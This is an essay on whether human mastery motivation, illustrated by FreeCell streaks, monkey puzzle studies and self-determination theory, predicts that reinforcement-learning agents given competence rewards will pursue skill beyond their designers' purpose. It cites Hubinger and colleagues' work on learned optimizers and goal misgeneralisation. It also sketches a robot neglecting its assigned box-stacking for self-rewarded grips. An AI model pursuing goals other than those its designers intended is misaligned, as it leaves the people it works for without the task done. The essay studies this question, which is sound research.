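# Human mastery motivation as evidence about competence rewards in trained agents

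## The question and the argument in outline

A competence drive is a motive to act effectively, or to become more skilled, even when doing so brings no other benefit. Psychologists have described such a motive under several names. Robert White called it effectance in 1959, and self-determination theorists count the need for competence as a basic psychological need. Engineers have built something similar into artificial agents by using competence rewards, which are training signals that reward an agent for skill, control, goal achievement or improvement, separately from the task its designers care about. People often keep improving at things well after it has stopped bringing them food, safety or money, which raises the possibility that agents with competence rewards will do the same.

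The solitaire game FreeCell provides a clear example of human mastery motivation. All 52 cards lie face up from the start and a careful player can win almost every deal, so the game is closer to a puzzle than a gamble. Keller's *FreeCell*, a guide that draws on more than 20 years of work by a small group of enthusiasts, describes Bob K., a retired chemist in the Atlanta area who began playing around 1996. On NetCELL, a server that doesn't let players undo moves, he won 12,856 games in a row before he misplaced a red three and lost. He later won 19,793 in a row under another name. By December 2013, another player had won 20,000 in a row and the streak was still running.

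Other players have put in comparable effort. In August 1994 Dave Ring recruited volunteers over the internet, eventually more than 100, to solve the 32,000 numbered deals in Microsoft's version of the game, and by April 1995 they had solved all but one. Almost two dozen people have since told Keller that they played the whole set alone. Nobody needs their solutions, since a website now offers computer-generated ones for the first million deals, except the impossible ones. A player who posts on the Straight Dope message board as StG called a 53-game streak "mundane and pointless", and in the same thread mentioned spending a day and a half on a single hard deal. Nobody seems to have counted how many players are this dedicated. In Microsoft's *Special event helps players set a record while celebrating the 30th anniversary* (2020), Paul Jensen, who runs the company's casual-games studio, put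 the number of monthly players at over 35 million, but that includes everyone who opens its solitaire collection, and many of them are presumably just passing the time.

The desire for status complicates the case. NetCELL publishes rankings and holds tournaments, and a journalist writing for Salon (1997) described chasing a rival named Tsai, whose streak stood at 40 when the writer's own had reached 36. Someone who plays to outrank Tsai is using skill to get status. The people who worked through Microsoft's 32,000 deals had less status to gain, because anyone can alter that program's statistics and a high score proves nothing to others, though they did write to Keller about what they had done. The desire for status therefore weakens the puzzle but doesn't remove it. Why would natural selection produce a creature that spends years on this, and would an artificial agent do the same if its designers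 rewarded it for competence?

### Reward, policy and goal

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The agent's rule for acting is its policy, usually written π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. In most current systems a neural network represents the policy, and training changes the network's weights.

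The reward shapes the agent during training. Once engineers fix the weights, the agent would act in the same way even if the reward function no longer existed. A high reward strengthens whatever produced the action that earned it, but this does not necessarily make reward the agent's goal. The reward function alone does not determine what the resulting policy aims at, if it aims at anything.

An intrinsic goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it leads to something else. As long as the means still leads to the end, an observer may be unable to tell which kind of goal an agent is pursuing. For example, a gambler who plays cards for money and an enthusiast who plays for the pleasure of playing well both try to win. The difference shows when they can no longer make money from the game, because only the enthusiast keeps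 playing.

Similarly, a creature's goals can differ from the function of its drives, meaning the effect for which selection kept them. Taste is the usual example. LessWrong's *adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds tracked fitness directly, people who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. They do not, because human taste evolved when calories were scarce. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight gives the example of a friend who buys a grapefruit or starts a weekly board-game night. If asked why, she will mention hunger or fun, and is very unlikely to mention the number of her genes in future generations.

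Natural selection does not require an animal to know or care about the evolutionary function of its drives. It is only the process by which genes that led to more copies of themselves became more common, and dynomight treats talk of evolution "trying" to do things as shorthand for this. An animal that eats when hungry and keeps warm when cold can leave descendants without any idea of descent. So Bob K. may have wanted only a clean run of wins, even if whatever motivated him once served to make his ancestors more capable.

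### Three uses of "intrinsic"

Psychologists, machine-learning researchers and philosophers apply the word "intrinsic" to different things. In psychology it describes motivation. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, report that psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when someone engages in it for its own sake, rather than to solve a specific problem of clear practical value. They wanted to apply the idea to machines because people gain broad competence this way, and because an agent with reusable skills could handle practical problems as they arose.

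In machine learning, "intrinsic" usually describes a reward signal that designers add for something like novelty or improvement, on top of any reward for the task. Competence rewards are of this kind. Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that no hard and fast feature separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward signals. They place both on a continuum that depends on how directly a signal relates to evolutionary success. Food would be near the direct end, and the pleasure of manipulating a puzzle box would be far towards the other.

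In its philosophical use, "intrinsic" describes goals, meaning what an agent seeks for its own sake. An agent can receive an intrinsic reward without acquiring an intrinsic goal. For example, a bonus for mastering new skills might produce only well-practised movements. In principle, an agent trained without any competence reward might also come to seek skill for its own sake, because skill so regularly preceded success. Arguing from intrinsic motivation in people to intrinsic rewards in machines, and then to intrinsic goals, therefore involves two separate inferences. Using the same word throughout can hide them, and each needs its own support.

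### An outer and an inner process

Two processes, one inside the other, shape both the card player and the artificial agent. The outer process sets the rewards, and the inner process learns from them. For people, the outer process is natural selection, which shaped what feels good over many generations, and the inner process is a lifetime of learning influenced by those feelings. For an artificial agent, the outer process is a designer's choice of reward function, and the inner process is a training run.

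A later paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, which shares the main title *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* with the 2004 paper, turned this picture into a formal framework. The framework has a fitness function F and a range of environments. For each candidate reward function r, an agent learns in an environment from that range, and F(h) scores its resulting history h. The optimal reward function is the r that gives the highest expected value of F(h). The agent learns only from r, not from F. An optimal r can reward something with no immediate bearing on fitness, provided that agents who pursue it end up fitter on average. In two computational experiments, the optimal rewards produced both extrinsically and intrinsically motivated behaviour.

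An optimal r is optimal on average across the environments used in the search, and the framework doesn't guarantee that it will work well in others. For example, a reward for manipulating objects may work very well in a world where the objects are food containers and tools, but may also keep rewarding the agent for handling playing cards in a world full of them.

Since *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have used humans as an example of a learned optimizer whose goals differ from what it was selected for. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but it produced brains that plan and search for good actions according to other objectives, so some people decide to have no children. The paper's comparison differs slightly from the one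 above, because Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to the training algorithm and the brain to the trained network. They are concerned with a mismatch between the reward and the agent's goal. When a designer takes evolution's place, there can also be an earlier mismatch between the designer's purpose and the reward.

### The argument

The case for learning about artificial agents from human mastery runs as follows.

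1. Selection built a competence drive into people because competence aided reproduction.
2. People follow the drive where competence no longer aids reproduction.
3. A competence reward stands to a designer's purpose as the drive stands to reproduction.
4. What happened in the human case is likely to happen in the artificial one.

If all four hold, agents with competence rewards are likely to pursue competence past the purpose for which their designers added the reward.

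Premise 1 is a claim about the past, and the fact that people play a lot of games does not show that selection gave them a drive for whatever games provide. dynomight warns against this inference with the example of short videos, which people watch for hours though nobody should conclude that people evolved to want short videos. It is safer to consider only motives that lasted and were strongly connected with reproductive success in the ancestral environment. The same essay borrows a list of seven motives from evolutionary psychology, from immediate physiological needs through status and finding a mate to parenting, and competence is not among them. A defender of that list could say that Bob K. was after esteem. Premise 1 therefore needs evidence that a competence drive exists apart from the desire for status, and that it was useful to the people who had it.

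The FreeCell players appear to support premise 2, but a hobby that seems useless may still bring friends or admirers. The phrase "no longer aids reproduction" also covers more than one way for a drive to exceed its function.

The analogy depends mostly on premise 3, and the resemblance it describes is real enough. Ancestors who enjoyed getting better at things presumably acquired skills that helped them raise children, and designers add competence rewards in the hope that a generally skilled agent will do better at the intended task. In both cases, the reward is for a means to a further end. But a designer who sees an agent wasting its time can change the reward the next morning, while natural selection works too slowly to readjust people to recent conditions, a point made on LessWrong about taste.

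Premise 4 bases a forecast on a single precedent. Dynomight considers whether a new system will keep doing what its makers want after circumstances change, and appropriately hedges: "The one example we have says: Maybe not." Hubinger and colleagues offered their own comparison with evolution as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. One case can prove that an outcome is possible, but claiming that it is likely in a different kind of system requires identifying a mechanism the two share.

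### The weak and the strong conclusion

"Pursue competence past the purpose" could refer to either of two conclusions. The weak conclusion is that an agent pursues competence past its designer's purpose while the designer still rewards it for doing so. The strong conclusion is that the agent continues after the reward has stopped. Suppose engineers want a robot to stack boxes and add a bonus for each new way of handling an object. If the robot can already stack perfectly well but spends its shift inventing grips because they earn the bonus, that supports the weak conclusion. If it still neglected the boxes for new grips after the engineers had removed the bonus, that would support the strong one.

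The weak conclusion needs comparatively little evidence, since ordinary reinforcement learning already gives a reason to expect it. Let the total reward be the task reward plus β times the competence reward, where β is a weight the designers choose. A change in policy that reduces expected task return by T and increases expected competence return by C raises the expected total return whenever βC is greater than T, so a successful learning algorithm will favour it. Researchers can test whether this happens in practice by leaving the competence reward on and measuring how much task performance the agent gives up for it.

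To support the strong conclusion, researchers must turn the bonus off and then rule out more mundane explanations for whatever behaviour persists. As Hubinger and colleagues note, a trained system's actions no longer depend directly on the objective that selected it, so some persistence is guaranteed. A robot with fixed weights will repeat its old grips in its old workshop because nothing has changed them. Behaviour in new surroundings is more informative. In a thought experiment from the same paper, an agent learns to reach the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in training, so only a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors can show which goal the agent learned. An equivalent test for competence would put the agent somewhere unfamiliar, where practising a new skill earns no reward and worsens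 its performance on the task. The test would also need a comparison agent that never had the bonus, since an agent may practise only because practice helps with a task that is still rewarded.

The human evidence bears more directly on the weaker conclusion than on the strong one. When Bob K. won his ten-thousandth game in a row, any contribution winning made to reproduction had presumably ended long before, but as far as anyone can tell, he still enjoyed it. The inner reward continued after it had stopped serving the outer process, as it does in a robot whose bonus is still switched on. The human counterpart of the strong conclusion would be a player who no longer enjoyed winning but kept practising anyway.

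## Competence as a motive in psychology

During the 1930s and 1940s, the drive-reduction theory of the American psychologist Clark Hull dominated research on motivation. According to Hull, behaviour begins with a bodily need, such as the need for food, water or sex. An unmet need creates a drive, an uncomfortable state such as hunger or thirst, that pushes the animal to act. If an action reduces the drive, the animal becomes more likely to repeat it in similar circumstances. For example, a hungry rat that gets food by pressing a lever will learn to press it, because eating made the rat less hungry. As Deci and Ryan point out in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (2000), the theory makes rest the natural state of an animal, because an animal that has met its bodily needs has no reason to do anything until the next one arises.

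But animals with no pressing bodily need still explore, handle objects and play. Psychologists had noticed this before Hull. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) recount that Robert Woodworth, who borrowed the word "drive" from mechanics, wrote in 1918 about the pleasure of being a cause.

Some of the best-known evidence against Hull came from Harry Harlow's monkey laboratory in Wisconsin. In 1950 Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer reported giving four rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle for 12 days, with no food or other reward for solving it. To open the puzzle, a monkey had to pull out a pin, undo a hook and lift a hinged cover. These monkeys then solved it more efficiently than four matched monkeys that had not practised. Adding food tended to disrupt the practised monkeys' performance. In another 1950 study, Harlow gave two monkeys a puzzle with six devices, and they were still working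 on it after ten hours.

These experiments were small, and the puzzles may have appealed partly because they relieved boredom, since a caged monkey has little else to do. But Hull's list of needs didn't include a need for something to do either. Harlow proposed that monkeys have a manipulation drive, and other researchers proposed drives to explore. Di Domenico and Ryan (2017), in *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation*, explain why adding drives did not fix the theory. The list kept growing, and the new drives did not work like the old ones. Eating ends hunger, but no comparable act ends exploration. Animals also look for things that make them more curious, but they don't try to become hungrier.

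Some psychoanalysts proposed that people explore unfamiliar things to reduce their anxiety about them. That might explain why an animal cautiously inspects a strange object before deciding whether to approach it. It is a less convincing explanation of why a child who finishes one puzzle looks for a harder one.

### White's argument for effectance

White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, argued that exploring, handling objects and playing all make an animal better at dealing with its surroundings. He called this ability competence and the motive behind it effectance. Effectance brings a pleasant feeling of efficacy, which comes from having an influence on something. In a 1963 passage quoted by Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026), White added that the result need not be intended. So an infant who hits a table with a spoon and is surprised by the noise can still enjoy having made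 it.

White also thought that effectance depends on novelty. An animal stays most interested in something familiar that keeps changing in response to its actions, and loses interest when the situation offers no new possibilities. FreeCell fits this description rather well, since the rules never change but every deal is different.

White located the source of effectance in the nervous system, describing it as "what the neuromuscular system wants to do when it is otherwise unoccupied". He did not count it as a need in Hull's sense, because no shortage elsewhere in the body produces it. Hunger grows as the body runs low on food and eases with eating, but a child with nothing to play with has no such shortage. Effectance operates in the intervals between hunger, pain and other emergencies, so a starving monkey that abandoned a puzzle to look for food would not be evidence against White.

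White's biological argument starts from how much young mammals, especially human children, have to learn. Children are born unable to walk, speak or use tools, and they take years to learn. If only hunger and fear made them act, a well-cared-for child would rarely practise anything, and a starving or frightened one would attend only to the emergency. A child who explores while she is safe and fed can build skills that might save her life in a later crisis. The argument gives a good reason why a motive to explore would be useful, but usefulness alone doesn't show that natural selection produced it.

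### How researchers measure the motive

White's concept of effectance is hard to test because almost everything an animal does has some effect. In 1978 the developmental psychologist Susan Harter proposed a revision that split the motive into components, which researchers could study separately in children of different ages. She considered the effects of failure as well as success, and how a child's pleasure depends on the difficulty of the task. She also gave parents and teachers a larger role in strengthening or weakening the motive. In her account, children whose attempts are encouraged by adults can learn to reward themselves for doing well, but those who mostly meet failure or disapproval may come to rely on other people's judgement and lose interest in challenges.

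Researchers who study infants and toddlers call the competence motive "mastery motivation". In a typical test, they give a child a toy that is moderately hard for her, such as a shape sorter, and time how long she keeps trying to solve it. They also record whether she smiles or shows other signs of pleasure. These measurements mean little if the toy is too easy or too hard. A child may put down an easy toy because she has finished with it, and an impossible toy because nothing she tries works.

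Calchei, Oo and Józsa (2023), in *Subject Specific Mastery Motivation in Moldovan Middle School Students*, describe the same two aspects, persistence and feeling, in older children. They gave more than 900 pupils in the fifth, seventh and ninth grades questionnaires with separate scales for different school subjects and one for pleasure in mastering things. Ratings for reading were about the same in all three grades, while ratings for art were lower in the higher grades. This suggests that a child's mastery motivation varies from one activity to another. But the researchers surveyed different children in each grade instead of following the same children over time, and pupils' ratings of their own persistence may not match how long they would work on a hard problem.

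Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory builds on White's work. It names three basic psychological needs: competence, autonomy (acting by one's own choice) and relatedness (being connected to other people). Researchers in this tradition often measure intrinsic motivation by free-choice time. They leave a participant alone with a puzzle and other things to do, and time how long she keeps working on the puzzle when nobody requires it. They also use questionnaires with statements such as "I think I am pretty good at this activity".

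These methods can give different answers. A student might rate herself as very good at a puzzle but drop it as soon as the experimenter leaves, or she might spend an hour on a puzzle that makes her feel hopeless. Free-choice time also does not show what someone does once the inner reward has stopped, because she may well be enjoying the puzzle, as Harlow's monkeys presumably were.

### Four meanings of competence

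In 2002, Deci and Ryan described competence as a felt sense of confidence and effectance, while their 2017 definition put more weight on using and expanding one's abilities. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) reproduces four facets of competence that Sebastian Deterding and colleagues identified in 2024 in texts on self-determination theory.

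The example of a pianist shows how the facets differ. She mastered a Chopin nocturne years ago, has just played it through without a mistake, and has the rest of the evening free. The table lists what she might do next if only one facet gave her satisfaction.

| Facet | What she finds satisfying | What she does next |
|---|---|---|
| Effectance | Seeing that her actions have consequences, intended or not | Plays anything that makes a sound or, if novelty matters as White thought, starts to improvise |
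| Skill use | Having a chance to use a skill, or noticing that she is using one | Plays the nocturne again, or another piece that uses the same technique |
| Task performance | Doing an intended task well, perhaps one that requires skill | Plays the nocturne again and avoids pieces she would play badly |
| Capacity growth | Noticing that her skills are getting stronger or more numerous | Starts a piece she cannot play yet |

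If a pianist plays a nocturne again, an observer can't tell whether she wants to use her skill or to perform well. A badly tuned piano could help separate the two. She would use the same technique, but the nocturne would sound terrible, which should matter more to her if she cares about the performance. In the 2026 version of their analysis, Deterding and colleagues dropped skill use and kept the other three facets.

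They also turned task performance and capacity growth into simple equations. Let s(t) be how well someone does on attempt t, from 0 for complete failure to 1 for complete success, and let C(t) be how far that attempt satisfies her need for competence. If competence means task performance, then

C(t) = s(t).

If it means capacity growth, then

C(t) = s(t) − s(t − 1).

Suppose the pianist scores 0.98 on the nocturne every evening. She also tries a new étude, scoring 0.30 on the first evening and 0.45 on the second. The task-performance equation gives her a reward of 0.98 for the nocturne and 0.45 for the étude, so she should go back to the nocturne. The capacity-growth equation gives her 0 for the nocturne and 0.15 for the étude, so she should continue with the étude. Her progress will eventually slow, and she should switch again when she expects to improve faster on another piece.

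Deterding and colleagues ran both equations with an easy, a moderate and a very hard task. When competence meant task performance, the easy task was always the most satisfying, whether or not people improved with practice. When it meant capacity growth, the hardest task was the most satisfying at first if people could learn it, and a fully mastered task gave no satisfaction.

There is evidence for both task performance and capacity growth as motives. In several studies, people reported feeling more competent as tasks became easier, which fits task performance. Yet players of very difficult video games choose to continue after failing repeatedly, and some say they find it motivating to learn from their failures, which sounds more like capacity growth. In a study of which tasks people chose in an online game, the best-fitting model combined task performance, capacity growth and the reduction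 of uncertainty, so people may well be motivated by several of these at once.

The FreeCell players seem to be a mixture too. After ten thousand consecutive wins, Bob K. can't have been improving much from one game to the next, so the pleasure of performing well better explains why he continued. StG's day and a half on one hard deal looks more like a wish to improve, or at least to succeed at something difficult. The difference between these motives affects how a competence drive could exceed its function. If the function is to acquire useful skills, someone who enjoys improving will get bored with each activity once she has little left to learn from it, though she may move on to another that is just as useless. Someone who enjoys performing well could repeat the same activity for the rest of her life.

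### Does competence behave like a need?

Deci and Ryan define a psychological need as an innate requirement for growth and well-being, and compare it to a plant's need for water. We know that plants need water because they flourish with it and wither without it. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) similarly treats competence, autonomy and relatedness as psychological equivalents of food, water and sex. Deci and Ryan claim that nobody develops in a healthy way if any of these three needs is neglected, whether or not the person consciously values it.

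Saying that competence is a need is a stronger claim than saying that people enjoy being good at things. Studies link frustrated competence to burnout and wanting to leave a job, but a person who keeps failing at work has other reasons to be unhappy, such as the risk of losing her income. To show that competence is a need, researchers would have to separate the harm of feeling incompetent from the practical consequences of failure.

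The need for competence also differs from hunger in how people respond when it goes unmet. The longer people go without food, the harder they look for it. Deci and Ryan think people may likewise try harder when a psychological need is frustrated, but that they adapt more readily, for example by becoming passive or finding a substitute. A student who keeps failing at mathematics might study more, or she might decide that mathematics is pointless.

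People don't always aim at competence when they satisfy their need for it. Deci and Ryan give the example of a man who becomes absorbed in playing a piece of music at a keyboard. He wouldn't enjoy it if he couldn't master the piece or if someone forced him to play, but he plays because the music interests him. So even if everyone needs competence, it doesn't follow that everyone pursues it as an intrinsic goal.

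In *A Surprising Source of Self-Motivation*, Fang, He and colleagues (2018) tested whether frustrating people's sense of competence makes them more eager to win at something else. They randomly divided 48 students at a Chinese university into two groups of 24. In the first session, everyone had to press a key when they thought three seconds had passed. The control group succeeded if they were within 0.25 seconds of the target, but the other group had to be within 0.07 seconds. In the second session, both groups tried to stop a visible stopwatch at three seconds, at the same moderate difficulty. Each session had 60 trials, and all the students were paid the same however well they did.

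The first session worked as intended. The frustrated group succeeded on only 16% of trials, compared with 55% in the control group, and reported more frustration (4.6 on a seven-point scale, against 3.1). But the groups then did about equally well with the stopwatch, succeeding on 50% and 48% of trials with almost identical average errors.

The groups differed in their brain activity. The researchers measured the feedback-related negativity, a negative shift in the brain's electrical activity about a quarter of a second after feedback that is usually stronger after a loss. This signal differed between losses and wins by 4.4 microvolts in the frustrated group and 2.1 in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Fang and colleagues interpreted the larger gap as a sign of stronger motivation to win.

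Another explanation is that the frustrated students were more surprised when they won. Under one of the two main theories of this signal, its size depends on how an outcome compares with what the person expected, and these students had just failed more than four times out of five. The two groups' average responses to losses were almost the same, and most of the difference came from their responses to wins, though neither comparison was significant on its own. The researchers also didn't ask the students to rate their motivation during the second task, because they worried about revealing the experiment's purpose. Fang and colleagues call the connection to intrinsic motivation speculative and note that prolonged frustration might have different effects. In an earlier experiment on relatedness, people who had felt rejected tried harder and performed better at a task that offered them acceptance.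 The stopwatch results show no comparable change in behaviour, so they are fairly weak evidence that people seek competence as they seek food.

### Vague definitions and formal models

Even a better experiment would be hard to interpret if researchers disagreed about what competence is. Deci and Ryan, for example, have given different accounts of "optimal challenge", the level of difficulty that people are supposed to prefer. In 1985 they wrote that intrinsically motivated people prefer tasks on which they have less than an even chance of success. In 2017 they wrote that people should succeed at the vast majority of the tasks they undertake, with very hard challenges only now and then. A teacher could therefore use the theory to justify exercises that students would usually fail or ones they would usually complete. When an experiment goes against the theory, a defender can also say that none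 of its tasks had the right difficulty.

The questionnaires add to the confusion. Deterding and colleagues examined three widely used ones and found that most of the statements about competence concern how well people do things. Only one of them asks about learning new skills. Students who were given harder work and improved quickly while making many mistakes might score low on competence even though they were satisfied with their progress.

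The existing research still has value. The questionnaires predict many outcomes expected under the theory, and the facets may usually occur together even though they have different meanings. Deterding and colleagues accept both points. They argue that formal models can make the theory more precise, because a researcher who writes an equation has to make choices that a verbal definition leaves open. To measure growth, for example, she must decide whether to compare the latest attempt with the previous one or with an average of several. She can then run the model and compare the behaviour it predicts with what people do.

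Lintunen and colleagues matched each of the four facets to reward formulas from machine learning. They found that formulas based on learning progress, the rate at which performance changes, could represent parts of skill use, task performance and capacity growth. One mechanism might therefore produce several of the facets, so some of the apparent confusion may be harmless. But they were unsure how effectance, or simply doing well at a task, relates to the rest.

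To determine which facets motivate people, researchers need to supplement the equations with experiments in which the models predict different choices. For example, they could offer the pianist her nocturne and several new pieces and record when she switches. Some psychologists doubt that equations can ever capture more than part of human motivation, because so much depends on the situation.

The equations also depart from the theory's definitions by using actual performance rather than how competent people feel. Deterding and colleagues expect the two to correspond closely. They reason that if the feeling evolved to help people become more capable, it would do this badly unless it tracked real improvement. But a feeling can track improvement accurately without tracking whether the improvement is useful, as when a FreeCell player correctly feels that she is getting better at the game.

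## What competence-seeking is for, and what it means to exceed that

White explains why competence is useful to a young animal, but an animal could become competent without finding competence pleasant. If it enjoyed only food, warmth and sex, it would still have a reason to learn to hunt, because hunting leads to food. Why might selection have added a separate reward for exploring and getting better at things?

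One reason people find competence rewarding is that the benefits of a skill often come late or rarely. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the learner did before a reward. If a person found only the birth of her children rewarding, she would reach adulthood having learned nothing, and she couldn't work out from a few births which of her millions of earlier actions had helped. Food comes more often, but a toddler's parents feed her whether or not she practises throwing. If she enjoys hitting what she aims at, the reward comes within a second or so, while she can still connect it with the throw.

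Singh, Lewis and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that children learn to enjoy exploring because it has led to food or comfort, as a follower of Hull could argue. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that connection. A learned reward also loses its appeal if it stops predicting the original one, but animals keep working for the chance to explore even when it brings no food or comfort. This is better evidence for a built-in motive to explore than for a built-in motive to improve, though the two may be closely related.

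Another reason is that learners are limited. Singh, Lewis and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world would leave the most descendants by wanting only descendants. An agent without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate steps such as eating. Competence could be another such step.

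### The optimal-reward account

Most work in reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed an evolutionary framework to explain its origin. In theories based on bodily balance, an animal gets a reward for keeping something like its temperature near a target. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that these theories still rely on evolution to explain the targets.

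Under the framework, a search compares candidate reward functions by the average fitness of the agents that learn from them. The candidates include a fitness-based reward, which depends only on fitness itself, so the optimal reward can never do worse on average, but it may do better by rewarding something else.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested this with a simulated animal in a 6 × 6 grid. Barriers divide the grid into four rooms, and two of its corners contain boxes. The boxes stay in the same corners throughout an agent's life, but the corners vary between agents. When an agent opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step, and the food escapes unless the agent eats it in that step. At every later step, an open box has a 10% chance of closing. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats.

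The agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. A function could therefore reward eating, opening boxes, or something useless like leaving both boxes open.

They ran the search under two conditions. In the constant condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the step condition, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so nothing an agent did in the first half of its life could immediately increase its fitness. In both conditions, agents ate more under the best reward function than under the best fitness-based one. The table gives the values the best functions assigned to a hungry agent.

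| State of the boxes | Constant condition | Step condition |
|---|---|---|
| One half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| One half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| One open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Eating earned more than any of these, between 0.3 and 0.7. In the constant condition, opening a box earned a positive reward. In the step condition, it earned a penalty, but a smaller one than doing anything else while hungry. Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe this as rewarding the agent for opening boxes. That is true only relative to the alternatives, but a smaller penalty is enough to make an agent prefer opening boxes.

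Agents in the step condition therefore "played" with the empty boxes. By the time food appeared, they had learned where the boxes were and how to reach them. They also learned to run back and forth between them to eat from both, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Running was usually better because an open box took ten steps on average to close, and reaching the other took fewer.

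Some of the other reward functions made agents play too much. These agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat. A search for fitness would discard these functions, so selection can limit the strength of a drive as well as create it.

The experiment shows that a reward for manipulating objects can be useful before there is any food to find. It doesn't show how often this happens in nature, because the researchers chose which features a reward could depend on and set the rate at which boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile. The reward is closer to effectance than to a reward for improvement, since an agent gets as much for opening its thousandth box as for its first.

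Its permanence distinguishes this reward from the shaping rewards engineers sometimes use, which speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Adding a shaping reward is equivalent to giving the agent different initial estimates, which further learning eventually overrides. In the step condition, a temporary bonus of this kind would help only if it lasted until the food arrived. The reward that worked did not depend on food arriving, so an agent would presumably have kept opening the boxes even if they had stayed empty forever.

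### Which learners benefit

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how far ahead an agent could plan. Their agent looked for worms in a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, and reaching it could require planning up to eight steps ahead. An agent that could plan only three steps ahead often found no reward within that range and moved at random. The researchers got it to search systematically by adding a reward of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action immediately earned nothing, while repeating one after ten steps earned 0.9.

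The added reward did not help an agent that did not plan, because that agent ignored its rewards and acted randomly. It also did not help one that could plan eight steps ahead, because that agent could always find its way to the worm. Between these extremes it helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that such rewards generally become less useful as agents become less limited. If so, a species that evolved better foresight could be left with a competence drive stronger than it needed.

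Singh, Lewis and colleagues used the same grid but hid the worm until the agent reached it. An agent rewarded only for eating caught about one worm in 10,000 steps, because it kept expecting food where it had found some before. An agent that moved at random caught about 61. The best reward function gave the search bonus almost seven times the weight of eating, and an agent with that reward caught about 409. The agent always needs to explore in this world, so a drive to explore that never fades is not excessive.

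These are rewards for exploring, and a search for the best ones might not favour effectance. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents three bonuses. An "agency" bonus, modelled on effectance, rewarded any action that changed the agent's position, direction or what it was carrying, and the other two rewarded novelty and closeness to the goal. Four evolutionary algorithms searched for the best way to change the weights of these bonuses during training. Human infants are thought to start with effectance, but all four algorithms gave novelty the most weight at first, on both tasks.

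One possible explanation is that an agent can collect the agency bonus by walking in circles. The experiment is also a weak test, because each search used a single random seed and the paper reports no significance tests. On one task, all four evolved schedules scored higher than the task reward alone (the best averaged 0.744, against 0.668), but on the other only one did. Agents that gave all three bonuses equal weight throughout scored zero on both tasks, so rewarding apparently useful behaviour can evidently do more harm than good if the balance is wrong.

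### Practice, surprises and display

A competence drive could have been useful to our ancestors in several ways. The simplest is practice for later tasks, such as hunting, making tools or looking after children. Chentanez and colleagues hoped to reproduce this function in machines. If practice is what the drive is for, time spent on a skill becomes excessive once the learner has mastered it and can keep it without more practice, or if she will never have occasion to use it.

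Another possibility is that the drive prepares people for the unexpected. Someone who has often lost her balance in play may recover better when she slips on a cliff path, even if she has never practised on one. On this view, it matters little whether a particular activity is useful, because the benefit comes from coping with varied and surprising situations. A child who invents a new pointless game every day is still doing what the drive is for, while an adult who repeats the same routine for years may not be.

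The drive could also exist because skill impresses potential mates and allies. Even a useless skill can do this, and its uselessness may help, since only someone with ability and time to spare can develop it. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) gives examples of essentially arbitrary goals from the Guinness Book of World Records. Terry Burrows cleaned three standard office windows in 9.14 seconds, and Bruce Masters visited 46,495 pubs. Neither achievement looks like practice for anything, but both got the men into a famous book. If the drive's function is display, a skill exceeds that function when nobody sees or admires it.

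It is tempting to test for display by asking whether people continue in private, but a motive that evolved for display might operate there too. Deterding, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering uncertainty*, describe a theory in which people internalise other people's judgements and feel pride or shame accordingly. In the version by the psychologist John Atkinson, the tendency to attempt a task is

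T = M × P × (1 − P),

where M is the strength of a person's motive to succeed and P is her probability of success. The last factor represents the greater pride of succeeding at something difficult. For a given M, the tendency is strongest when P is 0.5.

Bob K.'s loss after 12,856 wins suggests that he had about a 99.992% chance of winning any one game. P × (1 − P) is then about 0.00008, compared with a maximum of 0.25, so a single game should hardly have attracted him. But at those odds his chance of another streak as long was about 37%, for which P × (1 − P) is about 0.23. If Atkinson was right, the streak could have motivated Bob K. when the individual games no longer did. He might have felt proud of it even if nobody else had known.

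A skill may serve all three functions at once, which makes it hard to prove that competence-seeking exceeds them. Showing that a hobby is useless as practice does not show that it is useless as preparation for surprises or as display.

### By-products, average benefits and mismatch

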